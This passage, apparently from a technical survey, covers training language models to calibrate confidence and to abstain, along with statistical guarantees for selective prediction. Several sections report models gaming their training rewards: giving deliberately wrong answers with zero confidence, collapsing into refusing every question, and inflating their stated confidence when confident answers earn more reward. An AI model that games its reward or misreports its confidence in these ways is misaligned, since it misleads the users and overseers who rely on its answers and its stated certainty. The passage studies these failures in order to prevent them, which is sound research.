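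Proper scores are closely related to the penalties in Chow's rule. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that abstention rewards can be combined into confidence rewards under which a model gains nothing by misreporting its confidence. For example, suppose a threshold τ is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers only if its reported confidence r is at least τ. It receives the earlier reward of 1 − τ if the answer is right and −τ if it is wrong. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns r − r²/2 and a wrong one −r²/2. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − r)² and −r², which is one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. This reward therefore evaluates the reported confidence at every threshold, not just at the single threshold an abstention reward uses to evaluate the decision to answer.

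### Training with a correctness reward and a Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train language models with exactly this reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The expected reward is

p − (r − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (r − p)².

The best report is p, which earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, reporting those probabilities earns an average of 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

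Without the point for a correct answer, an honest report earns −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. A model can then get a perfect score by giving a certainly wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained an accurate model on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero. Applying the reward only to the text after the answer prevented this. They took this fix from earlier work on the method in *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni et al., 2026).

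Replacing the Brier score with another proper score can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. The logarithmic score penalizes a right answer by −ln r and a wrong one by −ln(1 − r), where r is the reported confidence, so its penalties have no upper limit. If a right answer also earns one point, a model that honestly reports its probability of being right, p, has a negative expected reward whenever p is below about 65%. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. In one test, the model had to guess the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. Training with the logarithmic score led it to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while the model trained with the Brier score kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version did not resort to deliberately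 wrong answers, although it was slightly less accurate than the Brier version.

The main experiments tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on two sets of questions. The first came from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed none, one or both of these paragraphs, so the model sometimes lacked the facts it needed. The second set was mathematics problems. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten bands by confidence.

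| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA: right | AUROC | Calibration error | Mathematics: right | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy only, probability of the answer's words | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 72.9% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy only, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 72.9% | 0.65 | 0.13 |
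| Accuracy only, second 7B model as estimator | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |

RLCR made a useless stated confidence informative with almost no loss of accuracy. The accuracy-trained model reported 90% or more on nearly every question, while the RLCR model used the whole range. But the table is weaker evidence that training for honest reports is better than filtering. On HotpotQA, the probability of the answer's words ranked answers slightly better than RLCR did, and on mathematics the second model ranked them much better. Someone with graded cases for setting a threshold could use either approach. RLCR's advantage is that one model both answers and states its confidence, and that confidence needs little correction, at least on familiar questions. On six other datasets, its calibration error rose to 0.21.

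Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to reflect. Prompting the accuracy-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. They then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.69 for RLCR, and its calibration error was 0.31. They explain that the abstention reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below one half. But the test favours RLCR, because the other model was not trained to state its confidence.

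### How an error penalty can silence a model

An abstention reward can also fail more completely. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model trained with an error penalty can learn to refuse every question, including those it would answer correctly.

Let g be the probability that the model answers a question instead of abstaining. With a penalty of L for an error, answering is worth m = (1 + L)p − L points on average, so the expected score is g × m. Training does not adjust g directly. It adjusts a logit v, which can take any value, and the logistic function converts v into a probability between 0 and 1. The slope of the expected score with respect to v is

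g(1 − g) × m.

Developers usually add a second force, a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If β is its strength and v₀ is the original logit, it pulls on v with a force of

g(1 − g) × β(v₀ − v).

Both expressions contain the factor g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.00001 when it answers once in 100,000 times. The reward for good answers and the pull towards the original model therefore both shrink towards zero as the model stops answering.

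This would do little harm if each question had its own logit, because v would rise on questions worth answering and fall on the others. It can do harm when questions share a logit. Suppose 80% of questions have a 25% chance of a right answer, 20% have a 95% chance, and the penalty is 4.5. Answering a hard question is then worth −3.125 points on average, answering an easy one is worth +0.725, and answering everything scores −2.36 points per question. Making the model less willing to answer hard and easy questions alike therefore raises the score, because it saves far more points on the hard questions than it loses on the easy ones.

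Never answering scores 0, while the best policy, answering only the easy questions, scores 0.145. A model that stops answering altogether still achieves 94% of the possible improvement. Its reward rises steadily on a training chart, which looks like success. Che and colleagues prove that the average loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time.

In their mathematical model, collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, abstaining is a separate action, and the decision to answer depends on a shared internal signal with a limited range. The model doesn't necessarily keep abstaining forever, since it can eventually learn to separate the easy questions, but the time this takes grows exponentially with how strongly the signal has to separate them.

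A somewhat stronger KL penalty for departing from the original model doesn't solve the problem. If that model answers 88% of the time, the penalty for never answering is only 2.1β. At a typical β of 0.01, that is about 0.02 points, while never answering avoids a loss of about 2 points in the example. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence would help, because the penalty would then grow without limit as g approached zero, but standard training doesn't use that direction.

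### How group normalisation changes the threshold

TruthRL trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which divides the difference between each reward and the group average by the standard deviation. Che and colleagues show that this division can cancel the penalty developers chose.

In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one answer, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and each abstention earns 0, so the answer's normalised value is √7, or 2.65. If the answer is wrong and the penalty is 4.5, its normalised value is −2.65. Normalisation has removed the size of the penalty, so training gives errors and right answers equal weight. The model's learned confidence threshold for answering therefore falls from 4.5/5.5, or 0.82, to 0.5.

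Under Chow's rule, answering a question with a 70% chance of a right answer has an expected score of −0.65, but the normalised reward still pushes the model to answer. This happens only when the model answers less than about once per group. When answers are more common, normalisation changes the speed of learning but not the threshold. On questions between the original and shifted thresholds, the reward therefore pushes the model to answer when answers are rare and to abstain when they are common. The answer rate settles at a level that depends on the group size, not on the penalty. Subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation avoids the shift.

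### The collapse in real models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions. Of the training questions, 80% were hard (15% to 35% of answers were right) and 20% were easy (at least 90% were right). The model had to begin each response with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing. Training did not divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation could not cause a collapse.

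In all three runs of the smaller model, the median probability of answering an easy question fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer those questions, the model still got 94% to 97% of them right. In a control run that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of training, the reward gradient was zero and the pull towards the original model was almost zero.

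The larger model abstained more at the start, answering only about half of the questions it could answer. It also collapsed within ten steps and answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps. It recovered before step 8,000, with a median probability of answering of 1.0 but a mean of 0.65, so it still abstained on some easy questions. There was only one run at this size.

The researchers then trained the same models to answer every question and report a confidence. They gave 2 points for a right answer, instead of RLCR's 1, and subtracted the Brier penalty. If a right answer earns w points, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right has an expected reward of p² + (w − 1)p. With w = 1, the slope is 2p, so a model that is almost always wrong gains almost nothing from a small improvement. Any w above 1 avoids this problem because the slope is then at least w − 1, even when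 p is near 0.

With the smaller model, coverage at the 0.82 threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The larger model reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a penalty of 0.05. These results show that the model did not stop answering, but they don't show that its reported confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. If the accuracy and the Brier penalty cover the same questions, reporting the overall accuracy as the confidence for every question would have given penalties of about 0.21 and 0.05. The confidence reports came from a small estimator that read the model's internal activations, not from the model's words.

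The theory does not imply that every abstention reward fails. Che and colleagues note that TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, which normalisation leaves unchanged, and that always answering may not have been a losing policy on its training questions. In TruthRL's main test, the untrained model got 53% of its answers right, just above the threshold of one half. The collapse experiments used one family of models and a mixture chosen to meet the first condition. Refusals in free text, without a fixed first symbol, have not been tested.

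A high penalty makes that condition easier to meet. At a penalty of 9, even Claude Fable 5.2's answers to the AA-Omniscience questions would meet it. Collapse is therefore most likely under the heavy penalties developers would choose for dangerous errors.

### Keeping the fallback as an action

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, also trace the collapse to a vanishing gradient, but they keep the fallback as an action. Their method, GracefulRL, changes what training maximises. They start from a reward of 1 for success, c for a fallback and 0 for an error. Here c is a reward between 0 and 1, not the cost of consulting a fallback. Attempting the task has a higher expected reward than falling back when p exceeds c, so c is also Chow's threshold. Instead of the expected reward, GracefulRL maximises

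(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)).

The logarithm keeps the gradient from vanishing when the model almost always falls back. Raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% adds only 0.001 to the expected reward, but it adds 0.69 to log P(success), as much as a rise from 40% to 80%.

In practice, the method divides credit by how often each outcome occurs in a batch of attempts. Suppose c is 0.4 and 32 attempts at a task produce one success, seven fallbacks and 24 errors. The success gets a weight of 0.6/1 + 0.4/8 = 0.65, each fallback gets 0.4/8 = 0.05, and each error gets 0. Training then subtracts the average weight, 0.03. Before that subtraction, a success counts 13 times as much as a fallback, compared with 2.5 times under the original reward.

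This protection depends on the batch containing a success. The proof that the gradient persists covers the average over all possible attempts, but if every attempt in a real batch falls back, they all have the same weight and the model learns nothing. In a maze experiment with c at 0.8, the method still collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts per update but kept some successes with 64.

In that maze, an agent can try to reach a distant goal within 50 steps or take an easy path to a safe square. With a fallback reward of 0.4, agents trained by two standard methods soon took the safe path every time. Under one of these methods, the agent stopped using the safe square at a reward of 0.1, still reached the goal sometimes at 0.2, and came to take the safe path every time at 0.3 and above. GracefulRL produced more successes and fewer errors than standard training with a continually adjusted fallback reward.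 The constant fallback in the maze differs from the failure on the factual questions because the agent had not yet learned to solve most mazes, and always taking the safe path stopped it from learning to.

Arora and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics. One model learned five levels of caution, which the user selects with an instruction such as "avoid guessing". This partly answers the objection that abstention training fixes a single threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) similarly trains models to follow an adjustable confidence target.

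On AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the larger model answered 79.1% of problems wrongly at c = 0 and 8.9% at c = 0.8, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The remaining answers were still not very reliable. The success rate was at most 20.9% at c = 0 and therefore at most 17.8% at c = 0.8, so at least a third of the model's answers at c = 0.8 were wrong. A model that answered only when it had more than an 80% chance of being right would get at most a fifth of its answers wrong.

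The same model, trained only on mathematics, was also tested on AbstentionBench, a set of questions from many fields, some of them unanswerable. The F1 score combines the share of the model's abstentions that were justified with the share of cases calling for abstention in which it abstained. F1 rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8, while a general assistant of the same size scored 0.590.

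In Minesweeper, a player uncovers squares and loses if one contains a mine. Finishing the board counted as success, and avoiding mines without finishing counted as a fallback. The first row of the table is for training that rewards only success.

| Training | Success | Error | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only (c = 0) | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
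| GracefulRL, c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| Standard method, c = 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At c = 0.5, the model made fewer errors and finished more boards. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely led it to positions from which winning was easier. The model trained only for success made most of its errors late in the game, when a risky move was its only chance of a reward. Minesweeper is also the best case for treating the fallback as an action, because there is no single answer to attach a confidence to and whether to risk a move depends on what the player can do afterwards.

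On mathematics, where both approaches apply, GracefulRL had more successes at the same error rate than RLCR with a threshold, for both model sizes. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of treating abstention as an action rather than a reported confidence, because GracefulRL also used the logarithmic objective, while RLCR used a standard method. The larger RLCR model's accuracy on AIME peaked around step 400 and then fell, while its Brier penalty kept improving. The smaller one ended up reporting only the confidence values 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Arora and colleagues suggest that an objective similar to GracefulRL's might help RLCR keep its accuracy.

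One possible reason for the lost accuracy is the reward formula. On a problem the model solves 5% of the time, the slope of p² is 0.1, so RLCR rewards a small improvement a tenth as much as ordinary accuracy training does. The extra weight for right answers that Che and colleagues recommend would fix this, but Arora and colleagues compared GracefulRL with the original RLCR, which lacks it. A fairer test would give both methods the same objective for solving problems.

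GracefulRL also reports limits to its approach. It studied only training on the model's own fresh attempts and did not test coding agents or long tasks. Developers who use it also have to define a suitable fallback for each kind of work, which may be hard when an agent has already made a change it cannot undo.

### What GracefulRL's objective favours on a single question

Suppose a question has a fixed chance p of success whenever the model attempts it, and let g be the probability of an attempt. Then P(success) is gp and P(error) is g(1 − p), so the objective is

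(1 − c) log(gp) + c log(1 − g(1 − p)).

Setting its slope with respect to g to zero gives

(1 − c)/g = c(1 − p)/(1 − g(1 − p)),

which simplifies to g(1 − p) = 1 − c. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the best attempt rate is

g = min(1, (1 − c)/(1 − p)).

Chow's rule has a sharp threshold, while this rate changes gradually. The table compares them at c = 0.8.

| Chance of success if attempted | Attempts under Chow's rule | Attempts under GracefulRL's objective | Resulting errors under GracefulRL's objective |
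|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 21% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 70% | 0% | 67% | 20% |
| 95% | 100% | 100% | 5% |

Below the threshold, the objective holds the error rate at 1 − c, even on questions the model has almost no chance of answering correctly. These occasional attempts are useful in training, because a model that always abstains gets no signal that its accuracy has improved. But they are a poor policy for deployment, where each attempt has a negative expected value under the original reward.

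The trained models were more cautious than this calculation predicts. The 8.9% error rate on AIME is well below 20%. At c = 0.4, the formula implies an attempt rate of at least 60% on every question, but the smaller model attempted only 42% of its training problems. One likely reason is that p isn't fixed. A model can start a solution and fall back if it is going badly, so it abandons its worst attempts. Batches without a success may also add caution, because they only train the model to prefer a fallback to an error.

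### When a proper score no longer secures honesty

A proper score rewards a model for accurately forecasting the grade, which can differ from the truth. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and also 30% of wrong ones. It then accepts 65% of answers that have a 50% chance of being right, so the model gets the best expected score on those answers by reporting a confidence of 0.65. A calibration test that uses the same grader would not detect this overconfidence.

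A grader can also be too strict. Che and colleagues checked 3,600 grades by hand and found that their grading program often rejected right answers with unusual wording. It measured 23% accuracy on the hard questions, but the corrected figure was about 30% to 35%. Training on such grades teaches a model to understate its confidence. Damani and colleagues reduced this problem in mathematics by using only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. Many real tasks have no such check.

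Honest reporting also stops being optimal when the reported confidence, r, affects another reward. The Brier score penalises small exaggerations lightly, since a report that is off by 0.1 loses only 0.01 points on average. If users rate confident answers higher, and this adds 0.2r to the reward, the best report becomes p + 0.1, where p is the model's chance of being right. A model with an 85% chance of being right would then report 95%.

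A bonus for passing the deployment threshold distorts confidence reports over a narrower range. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and a model earns an extra 0.01 points whenever the system uses its answer. The model then scores best by reporting exactly 0.9 for any answer whose true chance of being correct is between 0.8 and 0.9, so its reports are least reliable at the threshold, where the deployer relies on them most. Leaving the threshold to the deployer avoids this only if later training does not reward the model for having its answers used.

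## The case for guarantees that do not rest on the model's confidence

Most of the methods described so far depend on a model's uncertainty, whether developers read it from a finished model or train the model to act on it or report it. Other researchers want a guarantee that holds however poor the confidence score is, so that a bad score makes the system answer less often rather than make more errors. Such a guarantee can come from testing a threshold on cases with known answers, or from answering only where the data rule out every other answer.

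### Certifying a threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv's work on image classifiers includes a method called selection with guaranteed risk. It starts with a finished classifier, any confidence score, and m cases with known answers that played no part in training. The user chooses a target error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the cases by confidence and set a trial threshold at the middle one.
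2. Count the errors among the cases above the threshold, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate there.
3. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold so that the system answers more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
4. Repeat about log₂ m times, halving the remaining range each time.

If the n accepted cases contain e errors, the upper bound b is the error rate at which the chance of seeing e or fewer errors is exactly δ:

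Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. With no errors, this reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, so b is about ln(1/δ)/n. For a 95% guarantee, δ is 0.05 and ln 20 is 3.0, which gives a bound of about 3/n. Certifying an error rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 accepted cases without a single error. Any errors raise the number.

| Errors among accepted cases | 95% upper bound | Accepted cases needed to certify 1% | Accepted cases needed to certify 0.1% |
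|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 10,500 |

These figures assume a threshold fixed in advance. If the procedure searches for the threshold, the bound has to hold at every threshold it tries, so each of the k trials is allowed a failure probability of only δ/k. With about 6,000 cases, k is 13, and certifying an error rate of at most 0.1% takes about 5,600 error-free cases instead of 3,000. A system that answers only half of its cases needs twice as many labeled cases.

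The calculation doesn't use the quality of the score. Model A, which gave every answer a confidence of 80%, would fail to get a certificate for a 5% error rate. The search can also miss a target that another threshold would meet. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) points out that the search assumes a higher threshold always lowers the risk, which isn't true in an inversion zone. The bound at the final threshold is still valid, but it may be well above the target, so users have to check it.

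Geifman and El-Yaniv obtained their CIFAR-10 result at 79% coverage by setting a target error rate of 1% and a δ of 0.1%. The error rate on the test images was below the target, but the published bound of 0.99% seems too low. The calibration data had about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted images, for which the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%.

### Conformal abstention

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use held-out cases to set a threshold, without assuming anything about the model. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply it to language models. The model gives its most likely answer to a question, then ten more answers sampled with some randomness. The confidence score is the number of samples that the model itself judges to agree with the first answer.

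The developers then collect n questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, they count the wrong answers that the system would give, with abstentions counting as no error. They choose the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the error rate they can tolerate. With 99 questions and an α of 5%, the threshold can let through at most four wrong answers.

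The extra 1 stands for the next question, whose answer nobody has checked. Counting it as an error makes the threshold at least as strict as the one developers would choose if they knew all 100 answers, which would allow at most five errors. If the next question is equally likely to be any of the 100, the chance that the system answers it wrongly is at most 5%.

By this rule, an α of 0.1% requires 999 error-free questions, compared with 3,000 for the 95% certificate. This guarantee is weaker because it averages over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. An unlucky set can leave a particular system with an error rate above α.

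The error rate α is also a share of all questions, not of the answers given. At 50% coverage, an α of 5% allows 10% of the answers to be wrong. The table shows results for Gemini Pro, a 2023 Google model, on puzzles about when someone could have visited a place. The researchers used 3,200 calibration questions and an α of 10%. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Confidence score | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
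|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 11.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Probability of the answer's words | 21.9% | 8.4% | 10.8% |

Both scores met the target, but with the worse one the system abstained almost twice as often and still got more than 10% of its answers wrong. A stricter variant, meant to keep the error rate within 10% with 95% probability, had an average error rate of 11% or more with 300 calibration questions. The theorem makes that very unlikely, so there was probably a mistake in the implementation.

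No threshold can remove errors that get the highest score. If all ten samples agree with a wrong answer on 8% of questions, the system can meet a 5% error target only by abstaining on everything. The guarantee also covers only the errors that the grader catches. For the puzzles, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used a language model as the grader and found four mistakes in 100 grades checked by hand. By their calculation, the true error rate could be 5 percentage points above the measured one, so a 10% target guarantees only that the true rate is at most 15%.

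*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) instead bounds both how often the model answers and the chance that an answer it gives is right. Its method had the best average of those compared on six datasets, with 75.0% of the given answers right, so a valid guarantee can still leave one answer in four wrong.

Developers can also misread a conformal guarantee. Many conformal methods produce a set of possible labels that contains the right one in, say, 90% of cases. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024) warn in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* that if a model answers when the set has a single label and defers otherwise, its answers won't necessarily be 90% accurate. Suppose that 50 of 100 sets have one label, which is wrong ten times, and the other 50 have two labels and always include the right one. Then 90 of the 100 sets contain the right label, but only 40 of the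 50 single-label answers, or 80%, are right.

### Where an average guarantee stops

Both kinds of threshold rely on future cases resembling the calibration cases. The conformal guarantee formally requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration and future cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. A new scanner or a new group of patients can violate it, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

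Even with stable data, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. Suppose a system reads 10,000 scans with a certified error rate of at most 2%. It makes 90 errors on 9,000 adults and 100 errors on 1,000 children. The overall rate is 1.9%, within the certified limit, but the rate for children is 10%. Developers can certify each group separately if they have enough labels. For 20 groups and a target of 0.1%, they would need 60,000 accepted cases without an error. They can't certify individual cases this way, because each patient's scan would be a group of one.

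The average also stops being informative when someone seeks out the errors. Liang (2017), in slides on the long-term risks of AI, imagines a model that errs on 1% of inputs. An agent that maximises a score, or an adversary that minimises it, could steer towards those inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the example of spammers who look for explicit images that a filter misses. Once they find one, they can send it repeatedly, which raises the error rate on incoming images although the filter hasn't changed. The Alignment Forum post *reliable prediction* argues that standard learning guarantees are therefore too weak where one mistake can be catastrophic. Liang instead proposes requiring a model to give either the correct answer or "don't know" on every input.

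### Answering only where every candidate rule agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy meets this requirement under strong assumptions. It answers only where all the rules that fit the training data agree. Suppose a machine is safe below some unknown load between 0 and 10 and unsafe above it. Tests find it safe at loads of 2, 3.5 and 4, and unsafe at 6, 7 and 9. The limit must lie between 4 and 6, so the system answers "safe" up to 4 and "unsafe" from 6, and abstains in between.

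A system that answers only when all the remaining candidate rules agree can't make a mistake if the true rule is a single limit and the test results are correct. The true rule is then one of the remaining candidates, so any answer they all share is correct. This holds for each load separately, so a shift in the loads that turn up later can increase abstentions but can't cause an error. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other strategy that guarantees zero error can answer more cases, because a system that answers where two remaining candidates disagree may contradict the true rule.

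More tests narrow the gap. With n tests at random loads, the system abstains on about 2/n of the range on average, or 0.2% after 1,000 tests. But coverage also depends on how many kinds of rule the developers consider. The table uses the original six tests and assumes that future loads are spread evenly.

| Candidate rules | Where they all agree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Safe below one limit | Up to 4, and from 6 | 80% |
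| Safe within one interval | From 2 to 4, and from 6 | 60% |
| Any rule at all | Only at the six tested loads | 0% |

If the safe loads form an interval, very light loads might be unsafe too, so the tests no longer show whether loads below 2 are safe. If any rule is possible, developers can't use the result at one load to predict the result at another. They can guard against choosing too narrow a family of rules by widening it, but each widening reduces coverage.

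For a finite family of N rules and m training cases, the proven limit on the rejected share is, with 95% probability,

(0.69 N + 3)/m.

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 cases, the system rejects at most about 7%. The number of cases it needs grows with the number of rules, N, whereas in ordinary learning it grows only with the logarithm of N. A network with just 100 on-off weights has about 10³⁰ possible settings, far too many for this bound to be useful.

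In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example of zero coverage with linear classifiers, all cases lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true boundary is a straight line between them. The region where all candidates agree on a label lies inside a polygon whose corners are training cases. Its sides cut across the arc, so the polygon meets the arc only at its corners, and any new case falls outside, however many training cases there are. This arrangement is unusual, and coverage approaches 100% if the cases come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. But the bound grows steeply with the number of input features.

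Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, had already defined the goal as a learning method that is both reliable and useful. The method is reliable if the program it produces never gives a wrong yes or no. A program that always answers "I don't know" meets this requirement, so the method must also be useful, meaning that with high probability the program rarely gives that answer.

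They used a teacher to keep the number of candidate formulas small. Their example is a tax rule that defines who counts as a dependent. The teacher first labels examples of simple parts, such as "is my child or my parent", and then of parts that combine two earlier ones. The learner keeps every formula that fits the examples for each part. Each part has few possible formulas, even though the whole definition would have an enormous number. When the formulas disagree about an odd case, such as an underage great-great-great-granddaughter, the program abstains. This works only if someone can break the concept into parts and label examples of each.

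### Inputs that arrive in any order

Rivest and Sloan guarantee that abstentions will be rare only if future cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, drop this condition and let an adversary choose every input. The learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", and after each "I don't know" it sees the right answer. Its total number of abstentions must be limited.

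With N candidate rules and no noise, the model abstains at most N − 1 times, because every abstention eliminates at least one candidate. In one example, a bar has ten regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. There are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner has to abstain at most 89 times before predicting every evening correctly. Memorising the outcome for each group of customers could take 1,024 evenings.

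The method requires far more abstentions for other simple rules. Suppose an alarm should sound only when a certain subset of 40 conditions all hold. A learner that guesses "no alarm" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that is never allowed to make a mistake can need on the order of 2²⁰, or about a million, abstentions. Noise also increases the number of abstentions. To estimate one coin's chance of heads to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the learner may abstain 738 times.

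Goldwasser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by allowing a few errors and looking at the new inputs before answering. Developers train a classifier on labelled cases, then collect a batch of unlabelled new cases from any source. The algorithm searches for another rule in the family that agrees with the classifier on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new cases. It rejects every new case where the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such rule.

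Comparing the model with other rules that fit the training data can catch spammers who send the same image many times. If one of those rules labels the image differently, the many copies make the disagreement large enough to notice. A confidence threshold chosen before the attack would accept every copy if it accepted one, because they all get the same score.

The guarantee limits a sum:

share of ordinary cases rejected + share of new cases answered wrongly ≤ ε.

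Here "ordinary" cases are those drawn from the training distribution. The value of ε is roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of training cases and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of rules is. If d is 10 and n is 100,000, ε is about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the new cases also came from the training distribution, the error rate would be closer to 0.01%.

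No such limit is possible for the share of new cases rejected, because sometimes the system should reject nearly all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues mention lung scans showing COVID-19, which a classifier trained on scans from before 2019 would be unprepared for. They also warn that a system may reject one group of people far more often than another, which can itself be harmful, and recommend collecting more varied training data when it does.

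The method still assumes that the true rule hasn't changed and that it belongs to the chosen family. If the best rule in the family is wrong on 1% of cases, the unavoidable total of errors and rejections can be on the order of √0.01, or 10%.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

An agent that acts repeatedly faces a harder problem than a classifier, because small risks accumulate. If each of 1,000 actions has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it throughout is 37%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do but never observes how risky its actions were. They define regret as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, and want both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero over time.

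They assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did at a nearby input, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

This assumption alone isn't enough. Suppose L is 1 and a million inputs are spread evenly along a line with 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is correct, and advice about one section doesn't help with the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about half of them wrong. Each wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor would have avoided it for certain. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the regret of any agent that asks less and less often approaches 1.

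Their positive result therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent gives each policy in the family a weight and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor's advice. It asks the mentor about some inputs, chosen at random. For the others, it picks a policy according to the weights and finds the nearest past input at which the mentor took the action the policy proposes. If that input is too far away, the agent asks for help. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one.

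For T steps and inputs with n features, the bound on regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table gives these powers for a million steps. It leaves out constants and logarithms, which make the actual bounds larger.

| Input features | Regret | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
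| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 97% |

The agent becomes both safe and fairly independent with one or two features, but with 100 it could ask almost every time and the theorem would still guarantee little. These are upper limits, so a real agent might do much better.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where an action affects which situations come next and some changes are permanent. The agent has to earn a high reward as well as avoid disaster. Its total regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps. In both papers, the agent's safety depends on the mentor's. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

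### Unstable data and large models

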